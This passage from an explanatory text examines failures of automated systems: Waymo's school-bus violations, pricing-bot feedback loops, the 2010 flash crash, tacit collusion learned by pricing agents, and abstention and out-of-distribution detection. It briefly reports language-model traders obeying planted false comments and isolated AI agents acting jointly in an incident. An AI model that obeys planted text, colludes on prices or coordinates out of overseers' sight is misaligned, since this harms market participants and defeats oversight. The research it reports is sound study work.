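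Waymo refused, and the district's police chief told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", as quoted in Futurism's *Straight Bussin*. Waymo gave Reuters no reasons when asked, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025). The same article mentions another incident on 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the correction.

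The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo also collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals. If so, Waymo was now working on detection as well as on the rule about priority vehicles. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told the newspaper that ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket has no effect on a fleet of identical cars until an engineer finds the fault and sends out new software, although the correction then reaches every car.

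A mistake by a remote assistant, an employee who advises cars in unclear situations, caused one of the later incidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a question about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had done what Ghahramani wanted machines to do when they are unsure, but it had no further check on the assistant's answer.

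Austin's figures suggest that the correction reduced violations but didn't stop them. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March 2026, only six more than the 19 violations it had counted by 20 November. The rate over those 15 weeks, some of them holidays, was about 0.4 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

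In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has fixed the defect, on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The later period could easily contain more incidents even if the rate fell, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the corrected software for almost a year.

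Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. But most of Austin's known violations came before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count includes them, it must also include many later incidents that happened in other cities or drew no ticket. Waymo's cars could therefore have committed further violations without being cited.

### Waymo's defence

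Waymo generally answers such criticism by saying that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. In December 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR also reported that independent analyses by two technology publications supported the claim that the cars are safer.

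Even if both percentages are correct, they are averages over all driving, and the district was asking about stopped school buses, which account for very little of it. Waymo also said that its cars had handled stopped buses better than human drivers since the November update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If that is right, a pause during school hours could have made children less safe, because some passengers would have gone by human-driven car instead.

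Human drivers do set a low standard. Education Week (2026) cites an estimate, based on surveys by an association of school transport officials, that they break school-bus laws 42 million times a year. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But a fair comparison would require dividing the violations by human drivers and by Waymo's cars by the number of times each group meets a stopped bus. Waymo said in its recall notice that its safety board had reviewed the human rate before deciding on the recall, but it gave no figures there for human drivers or its own cars. Without them, the district could not have judged whether the refusal was reasonable. The request was also narrow, since it would have left the cars free to operate at midday, at night and at weekends.

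### Flooded streets

In late April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an article on the news aggregation site Head Topics. The car's software detected that the water might be too deep, and the car slowed but did not stop. Waymo then removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas while it worked on a technical fix.

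In this case the car detected the hazard and classed it as possibly serious, but did not respond appropriately. Slowing down is a sensible response to many kinds of uncertainty because it gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less severe. It helps much less with deep water, which can stall or carry off even a slow car.

A simple calculation shows what a planner has to weigh. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, C the harm of driving into deep water, and c the cost of turning back. The car should turn back whenever

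p × C > c

If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, the car should turn back whenever the probability that the water is too deep exceeds one in a thousand. A car that detects water that may be too deep and continues either has a much higher threshold or does not use that information when choosing its route. It is unclear from the published account which happened in San Antonio.

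Waymo responded differently than it had in Austin. It restricted where its cars could drive until it had a fix, a measure similar to the school district's request that it stop driving during certain hours. Avoiding a few roads probably cost the company less than suspending morning and afternoon service across a whole city would have. It is also easier to justify when the roads at risk are known beforehand, whereas a school bus can stop on almost any street.

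### Three sources of unfamiliarity

In these failures, the cars were not ready for three kinds of situation, which call for different checks: an object the system has never seen, a familiar object in an unexpected place, and a shift caused by the developer's own update.

None of the cases above is a clear example of a system meeting an object it had never seen, which is what most people imagine when they hear about unfamiliar situations. The nearest is the class "other" in Uber's software, which covered objects the classifier could not identify. The label was useful, but the rule attached to it was unsafe because an unidentified object can move. A more cautious rule would allow for the object moving into the car's lane and slow the car early. The car would also brake more often for plastic bags and shadows, which is the kind of false alarm Uber was trying to avoid.

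The woman in Tempe was crossing a dark street with a bicycle where there was no crosswalk. Pedestrians, bicycles and dark streets are all common, so a check that compared each of them separately with the training data might have missed that the combination was unusual. The Tesla crash was similar, because a truck is much less familiar from the side than from behind. Roadworks can also make a familiar road unfamiliar. Head Topics also describes how Waymo cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks in the spring of 2026, in one case despite a sign that closed a ramp.

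More data of the usual kind does not reliably prevent such failures. A million more pictures of people on crosswalks would do little to prepare a system for a person crossing elsewhere, and could even strengthen a learned association between pedestrians and painted stripes. In Tempe, though, the gap was partly in rules that people had chosen, and they could have found it by thinking, since anyone who has driven in a city knows that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Developers can list such combinations of ordinary things and stage them on a test track instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic.

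In the school-bus case, the developer's own update created the shift. The buses, their lights and the children were the same in September as in the spring, but the rule about priority vehicles now received its information from a new prediction program. The rule had worked acceptably with the old predictions but not with the new ones. A monitor that looked for strange camera images would have found nothing, because the images were ordinary.

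An update also weakens the evidence from earlier test miles, because the car drove them using the old predictions. The guarantee in the previous section holds only for a system that its developers have stopped changing. Developers can recover part of the evidence with little effort by running recorded encounters, such as every stop for a school bus in the past year, through the new release. This works well until the new software makes a different choice from the old, because the recording does not show what the bus driver and the children would have done if the car had started to move. To test what happens after that point, developers need a simulation that predicts how people react, and those predictions can be wrong.

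## How algorithms fail by interacting

A pricing program tested on last month's prices faces rivals that cannot respond to it, just as a driving program tested on recorded drives faces other drivers who cannot react to it. Once the pricing program is in use, rival programs read its prices and change their own. Deploying it causes a distribution shift for every rival, and their responses then change the inputs it receives. Several systems can therefore fail together even though each passed every test alone.

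### Two booksellers

Amazon lets outside booksellers use programs that set a price based on what others charge for the same title. In April 2011, two sellers' programs each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than $1.7 million, while used copies started at $35.54. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the two pricing rules by watching the page. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

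Both rules make some sense. Profnath apparently wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook, which had far more customer ratings, did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup.

Let p be bordeebook's price at the start of a round. Profnath moves to 0.9983p, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983p, or about 1.2684p. After n rounds,

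pₙ = p₀ × 1.2684ⁿ

The price doubles every 2.9 rounds. Bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57 on the second day that Eisen watched. Applying the formula for eight more rounds, with the multipliers unrounded, gives a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak he recorded on 18 April. Starting from an ordinary price of $100, the book would have taken about 52 rounds to reach that peak.

Engineers call the factor by which one full round of such a loop multiplies the price its gain. With a gain of g and a starting price of p₀, the price after n rounds is gⁿp₀. If g is above one, the price passes any limit L, however large, once n exceeds ln(L/p₀) / ln(g), and if g is below one, the price shrinks towards zero. The gain is the product of the two sellers' multipliers, and neither seller had chosen the other's multiplier.

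Testing either program against recorded prices would have found nothing wrong. If a rival's price stays at $40, bordeebook's program sets its own at $50.82 and keeps it there. Testing that program against a copy of itself would have exposed the problem at once, because the two copies would multiply the price by 1.61 each round. Two copies of profnath's program would multiply it by 0.9966 each round, halving the price in about 200 rounds, so a short test could miss the fault.

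A price cap in either program would have stopped the climb. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's price would have settled at $254.12 and neither would have moved again. The cap would have limited the damage, but both prices would still have been too high because the pricing rules would be unchanged. The program could also have alerted the seller whenever its price reached the cap. Eisen remarked that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. Somebody eventually noticed, because on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's program then lowered its price to $134.97.

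A loop can do harm even when its gain is below one. Suppose that a disturbance of size d comes back as gd, then as g²d, and so on. The total is

d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g)

A loop with a gain of 0.5 doubles the disturbance, and one with a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The gain can change while the loop is running, for example when some participants leave a market and each remaining order moves the price further.

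### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the US futures and share regulators. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, recalled in *Crash Cart* that economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that by mid-afternoon sellers were having difficulty finding buyers.

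At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had sold a position this large in a day once before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The new sale took about 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours for the earlier one.

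Tying sales to volume is a common way to avoid swamping a market, because heavy trading usually means many people are willing to buy. On 6 May that relation did not hold. The first buyers were largely high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a position for seconds or minutes and try to keep it small. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the fund's program for buyers, and the price fell by about 3%.

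With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began rapidly trading contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

This is a second loop. If each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, the program then sells another 0.09k contracts, so the loop's gain is 0.09k. The gain is 0.45 when k is 5 and exceeds one when k is above about 11. Nobody has established what k was that afternoon. The program had a fixed total to sell, so the loop could affect only how fast it sold, but speed mattered when buyers were disappearing. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini market fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price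 dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving participants time to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought back the missing demand. The company had an interest in saying so, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. But the joint report's figures fit this explanation. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 while the price was recovering. Since the fund was still selling, the price must have recovered because buyers returned.

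Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond a set threshold, so that staff could check for faulty data and reassess the firm's risk. The fall in the E-mini triggered many of these pauses at about the same time. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew from the market completely. In some shares, the only orders left were stub quotes, which market makers had placed at absurd prices because the rules required them to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

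The safety pause was a reasonable fallback for a single firm because it protected the firm as long as others kept trading. Each firm could have tested its pause thoroughly without finding a fault. If 20 firms each pause on one day in 100, independently of one another, they practically never all pause together. If the same price fall triggers every pause, all 20 firms pause together on one day in 100. Robotaxis that all call for remote help at once have a similar problem. Unlike the firms' pauses, the exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, and regulators later wrote wider versions of it into exchange rules.

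### What caused the crash

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The researchers concluded that high-frequency trading did not cause the crash, although they said in an earlier version that it had made the price swings worse. Both statements can be true, because an inventory rule that did no harm on Monday could add to a fall on Thursday once the market had changed. A monitor that compared each firm's behaviour with its own past would have detected no change.

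In April 2015 the US authorities added another explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came near. On 6 May 2010 these orders made up at least a fifth of visible sell orders in the E-mini. Other traders' programs treated such orders as a sign that the price was about to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

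His guilt does not settle how much he contributed to the crash, which Chilton summarized by saying "there was no one culprit". According to the complaint, his program ran for more than two hours and stopped at 2:40 p.m., before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. But his false orders may have helped drive buyers away before then. How much the fund's program contributed is also debatable, since it kept selling while prices recovered. Nobody seriously disputes that it was selling into a market with few willing buyers.

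The selling program, the safety pauses and the booksellers' programs all followed rules that people had written. Machine learning did not cause these failures. An engineer with all the rules in one place could have worked out the loops in advance.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A program that learns its own rule takes away even that possibility, because its developers may not know what it will do when a rival responds. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this in a simulated market where firms sell similar products and repeatedly set prices. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with one entry, Q, for each combination of a situation and a price. The entry estimates the present and future profit from choosing that price. After every round the program updates the entry that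 it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α controls the speed of learning and δ the weight of future profit. In the main experiment, two firms chose among 15 prices and based each choice on both prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, the price at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price alone. When the researchers made one program undercut the other, its rival temporarily cut prices too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the threat of punishment keeps prices high without any agreement. The programs still colluded when the researchers changed the number of firms or gave them different costs.

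A high price alone does not show that sellers are enforcing it by punishing price cuts. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing the rival's next price in the two versions. The score is the fraction of the cut that the rival follows. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 scores 1. Even a seller that only maximises its current profit follows between 0.29 and 0.44 of a cut, so a response must exceed that range to count as punishment.

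Tran and Yu ran this test on Q-learners and on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that they had trained by trial and error against different rivals. After training, they paired each model with a copy of itself. In the table, a price index of 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge.

| Pricing program | Price index | Rival's response per unit of a cut | Does cutting the price pay? |
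|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Language model trained against itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| Trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against a rival that undercuts | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

The last two rows show why such a market is hard to judge from outside. Both pairs charge nearly the same price and earn the same profits, but only the second pair would punish a price cut. The result in the last row is fragile. It comes from one training run, and a 10% cut lost money in only four of the nine runs. The models were very small, so the table is better evidence of what price data can fail to show than of what leading models would learn.

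### Traders that learn

In a financial market, traders who know something about an asset's value can gain by trading less aggressively, because an aggressive order moves the price and reveals what they know. In Tran and Yu's version of the standard model, when two such traders both limit their orders, they earn 9/8 of the competitive profit. This harms other investors by making prices less informative.

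Dou, Goldstein and Ji put Q-learners into a market of this kind and found that they held back without agreement or communication. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes the two causes their study identified. One is the threat of punishment, as in the pricing game, which works only when prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large. The other, which they call artificial stupidity, is a bias that all the learners share. Random trading by others sometimes makes a good aggressive order lose money. If a learner lowers its estimate of the order's value after a few bad results, it stops placing that order and never corrects the estimate. Cautious orders lose less from this randomness, so the learners keep using them.

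Tran and Yu's forced deviations support the second explanation in their own version of the market. The learners closed 86% of the gap between competitive trading and a cartel's, but when one trader broke away, the others did not respond, and it gained 23% of a round's competitive profit. The bias disappeared when the researchers let the learners update their estimates for orders they had not placed. A regulator could therefore fix this market by changing the learning method, but not by trying to break up a cartel, because no trader is enforcing one.

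Learned collusion is also less general than early results suggested. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven standard learning methods in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. One method, UCB, which favours options whose value is still uncertain, kept prices near the ceiling when it competed against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 had prices in the competitive range after ten million rounds. When neither learner used its rival's price, reaching that range took a median of 600,000 rounds. At one price change an hour, that would take 68 years, and buyers would pay higher prices until then.

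### Language models as sellers and traders

A language model's training text shapes how it behaves in a market, and it can follow a strategy from the first round. In 2024 and 2025, researchers began testing how groups of these models behave. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), for instance, compared sellers that could message one another with sellers that could not, and varied the models and the pressure from an authority.

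Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on how a firm connects the model to the market. When models set a price every round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, pairs could keep prices well above cost. When models instead saw summaries of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose the probabilities the system used to draw their prices, pairs moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference. In some markets that mixed the two arrangements, one model held a high price and the other learned to sell just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

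In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested whether fourteen models would produce price bubbles. In the basic design, each market had 20 traders running the same model, and each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. Cash earned 5% per round, so 14 units of cash also earned 0.7. A share was therefore worth 14 throughout the 20 rounds, and the traders had the information to work this out.

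Prices nevertheless rose above that value in some markets and then fell. The models forecast that recent price changes would continue, and they traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. This creates another loop, in which a price rise leads to forecasts of a further rise, and buying on those forecasts pushes the price up. The bubbles were smaller when instructions discouraged these habits and larger when instructions encouraged them. A firm can use such instructions to discourage the habits in its own traders, but it can't control the instructions given to anyone else's.

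A different danger arises when models make the same mistakes. If N traders each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term vanishes, leaving the second. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated these quantities by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They measured how far the models' decisions moved together after allowing for the gap between an asset's price and its value. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were averaged. With 100 traders, the variance of the average would be about 48 times what it would be if their errors were independent.

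The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. If this holds generally, buying models from several companies offers less protection than it seems to. But the evidence is thin. The seven models form 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, which two good traders might sensibly respond to in the same way. The method would count that agreement as correlated error.

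Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for 100 rounds, with one asset whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the value more closely. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

In another experiment, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. The average gap rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% without the false comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured obedience to planted instructions.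 That distinction may matter little in a real market, where many traders' models could read the same planted text.

### From simulations to real markets

A simulation can show that a failure is possible and how it would develop, but not how often it would occur in a real market. In all these experiments, the researchers chose who took part. In real markets, new sellers can enter when prices are high, people may notice an absurd price and trade against it, and firms change their programs when they lose money. Ross and colleagues list other omissions, including assets whose prices move together and traders who adapt strategically, and note that these could strengthen or weaken the effects.

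Nobody outside the firms knows how many traders use similar models with similar instructions, so nobody can put a real market's value of ρ into the formula. Evidence that separate AI agents can act jointly also comes from outside simulations. According to METR, an AI evaluation organisation, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another acted together in a real incident in July 2026.

A firm can still test for failures that its own program might help cause. It can run the program against copies of itself and against rivals that respond, make one participant do something unusual, and measure whether the disturbance grows or dies away. If the disturbance grows (a gain above one), the firm has a good reason not to deploy the program, but if it dies away, the test shows only that the interaction is stable with the rivals the firm thought to include.

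## Recognising an unfamiliar case or an unsure prediction

No test covers every rival, road or patient that a system will meet, but the system can avoid some errors by abstaining on doubtful cases. To do this, it needs a score for each case that tracks how likely its answer is to be right, and a threshold below which it hands the case over.

### When to hand a case over

Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, E the cost of an error and H the cost of handing the case over. A right answer costs nothing, so deciding costs (1 − p) × E on average, while handing over always costs H. The system should therefore decide only if

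(1 − p) × E ≤ H, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − H / E

If the penalty is 2 for handing over a case and 100 for an error, the system should decide only when it is at least 98% sure. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the rule behind this threshold, and later work on abstention builds on it.

H should include the mistakes of whoever takes over. If a doctor's time costs 1 and the doctor gets 1% of cases wrong, handing over costs 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2. Doctors also find some cases harder than others, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of handing over vary from case to case. For a scan that the doctor would misread 10% of the time, H is 11 and the threshold drops to 89%.

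Errors can also differ in severity. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule. The system calculates the expected loss of each possible answer, picks the answer with the lowest, and hands the case over if even that loss exceeds H, the loss assigned to a handover. Suppose missing a cancer has a loss of 100, calling back a healthy patient 5, and handing the scan to a doctor 2. The system should then clear a patient only if the probability of cancer is at most 2%, call the patient back if it is at least 60%, and hand the scan to a doctor otherwise.

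### Deciding fewer cases to make fewer errors

A higher threshold lowers the error rate among the cases that the system decides, which researchers call the selective risk. It also lowers the share of cases decided, or coverage. Suppose that a system has accurate confidences for 1,000 cases, with 700 cases at 99.5%, 200 at 95% and 100 at 70%. With costs of 2 and 100 as before, the choices are:

| Policy | Share decided | Error rate among decided cases | Total cost |
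|---|---|---|---|
| Decide everything | 100% | 4.35% | 4,350 |
| Decide at 90% confidence or more | 90% | 1.5% | 1,550 |
| Decide at 98% confidence or more | 70% | 0.5% | 950 |
| Hand everything over | 0% | – | 2,000 |

A hospital that cannot put a number on the harm of a missed cancer can instead fix the error rate it will accept and ask for the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and ask for the lowest error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that all three aims lead to the same procedure, which is to rank cases by their chance of error and cut the list at a threshold. The accepted error rate is an average, so the chance of error can be higher in some of the cases the program decides. In the second row of the table, a hospital that accepted an error rate of 1.5% would let the program decide 200 cases in which it has a 5% chance of being wrong.

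Real networks may have to leave many cases undecided to reach a low error rate. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv reached an error rate of 2% on ImageNet by deciding only 60% of the images, which would have left people to label the other 40%. Their measure was lenient, because it counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. Language models also have to answer fewer queries to lower their risk, according to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026).

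### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability of being right. If a program reports 98% for cases it gets right only 90% of the time, each of those decisions costs 10 on average, five times as much as handing over. Ovadia's team found gaps this large or larger on distorted photographs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and handovers when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images.

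The rule tolerates errors in the estimated probability unless they move a case across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because the system decides either way.

Developers can also choose a confidence cutoff without exact probabilities. They sort labelled held-out cases by confidence and pick the lowest cutoff at which the error rate among the cases at or above it is acceptable. The confidence score then only has to rank cases correctly. As *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains, researchers measure this ranking by plotting the error rate among the cases a system answers (selective risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage), then taking the area under this risk-coverage curve.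 A smaller area is better. But a cutoff chosen on held-out cases is reliable only while new cases resemble them.

In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a strategy that uses agreement instead of confidence to decide when to answer. The system answers only if every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the labels contain no mistakes and one of those rules is always right, then every unanimous answer is right, even for an input unlike any in training. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts that, with a finite set of rules, the share of cases the system answers also approaches 100% as the training set grows. In unfamiliar conditions the rules would disagree more often, so the system would answer fewer cases but remain as accurate on those it did answer. However, so many neural networks fit any training set that they would hardly ever all agree. An ensemble of ten networks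 is a rough substitute, but all ten can learn the same shortcut and agree on a wrong answer.

### Conformal prediction

A system can also report several answers when it is unsure. Conformal prediction chooses these sets of answers with a guarantee on how often they contain the right one. Suppose a developer wants sets that miss the right answer at most 5% of the time, and has 999 held-out cases with known answers.

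1. The developer scores each held-out case as 1 minus the confidence that the system gave to the right answer. A high score means that the system did badly.
2. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 950th, because 950 is 95% of 999 + 1. Suppose that this score is 0.85.
3. For each new case, the system outputs every answer that would score 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a confidence of at least 15%.

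If the system gives a patient a 60% probability of flu, 25% of pneumonia and 10% of tuberculosis, the prediction set is "flu or pneumonia". With n held-out cases and a permitted miss rate m, the cutoff is the score whose position is (n + 1)(1 − m), rounded up to a whole number.

The proof assumes only that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This is true however good or bad the system is, but a poor system's sets are too large to be useful.

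This guarantee is an average over all cases, so misses can still be frequent in fog. It also doesn't carry over to the subset of cases that a system decides itself. Suppose the system decides whenever its set contains a single answer, which happens in 500 cases out of 1,000. All 50 permitted misses could be among those 500, for an error rate of 10%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) controls the risk among accepted cases by calibrating two thresholds together, one for accepting a case and one for including an answer in the set. The method still assumes exchangeable data.

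A distribution shift breaks that assumption. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, which used a four-legged robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. They trained one model to predict the next video frame in successful readings and another to predict it in known kinds of failure, such as a blocked view. They set a conformal-style cutoff for each model's score, using 45 videos of successes and 37 of failures, and counted a video as an anomaly if its scores exceeded both cutoffs. The system told successes, known failures and anomalies apart with over 90% accuracy, although the anomalies were glare, shadows and blur that the researchers had collected themselves.

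Ho and colleagues could not assume exchangeability, so they did not claim the conformal guarantee. They warn that changes in weather or operators, or worn hardware, can make old cutoffs misleading. Small calibration sets also limit the guarantee. With 37 videos, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 38, or 2.6%, even if conditions never change.

Adaptive versions of the method recover part of the guarantee by moving the cutoff as right answers come in. A common rule changes the miss rate used in the calculation after every case:

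next setting = current setting + g × (m − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and g is a small step size. With m = 0.05 and g = 0.01, one miss lowers the setting by 0.0095, which makes the next sets larger, and 19 hits in a row bring it back. The adjustments force the long-run miss rate towards m however the data change. After 10,000 cases, the overall miss rate must be within about one percentage point of 5%.

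That is weaker than it sounds, because the sets can repeatedly miss the right answer just after a shift, when errors may be most dangerous, and make up for it later by including nearly every answer. The method also needs the right answer to each case soon after the prediction, so it suits sales forecasts but not loan decisions.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system to withhold a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies when the system cannot work out the right answer from the input, for example because two diseases produce the same symptoms. Novelty rejection applies when the input differs too much from the training examples. A standard classifier learns how likely each answer is for a given input, p(y | x), but learns little about how common that input is, p(x). Developers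 can add a separate filter to any existing system to supply this information, but the filter does not take into account the mistakes the system makes.

Many detectors of out-of-distribution inputs start from the classifier because it is already available. The simplest flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability, its confidence in its top answer, is low. This method misses inputs that are far from the training data but to which the classifier still gives a high probability.

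Energy uses the raw scores f that the network computes before it turns them into confidences:

energy = −ln( e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K) )

Confidence depends only on the differences between these scores. Scores of 10 and 5 give the top answer 99.3% confidence, and so do scores of 2 and −3. Energy also depends on the size of the scores, so it is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second. Training tends to produce large scores, and therefore low energy, on familiar inputs, so the detector flags an input if its energy is high.

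Distance-based detectors look at the features, the list of numbers that a network's last internal layer passes to its final step. For each class, the developer computes the average feature list μ of the training examples and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. The score for an input with features z is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class average:

distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

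With a single feature, this is (z − μ)² / σ², where σ is the feature's standard deviation. A gap of 3 between z and μ gives 9 if σ is 1, but only 1 if σ is 3, because a gap of that size is ordinary for a feature that varies that much.

Researchers evaluate all three scores by mixing familiar inputs with inputs from another collection. One measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Another, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

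The results are poor by the second measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image models trained to recognise the ImageNet classes. Detectors based on confidence or energy scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to wrongly flag one familiar image in 20.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even a far better detector would have trouble with rare events. Suppose that it catches 95% of novel inputs, raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, and runs in a place where one input in 10,000 is novel. Out of a million inputs, 100 are novel and it catches 95 of them. It also raises alarms on 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995. The share of alarms that are right is

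95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.19%

A person checking these alarms would see about 526 false ones for every real one, and would probably soon stop looking carefully. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one familiar input in 20 to about one in 10,500. A test with 10,000 familiar images could not confirm such a rate, because it would produce only about one false alarm at that rate.

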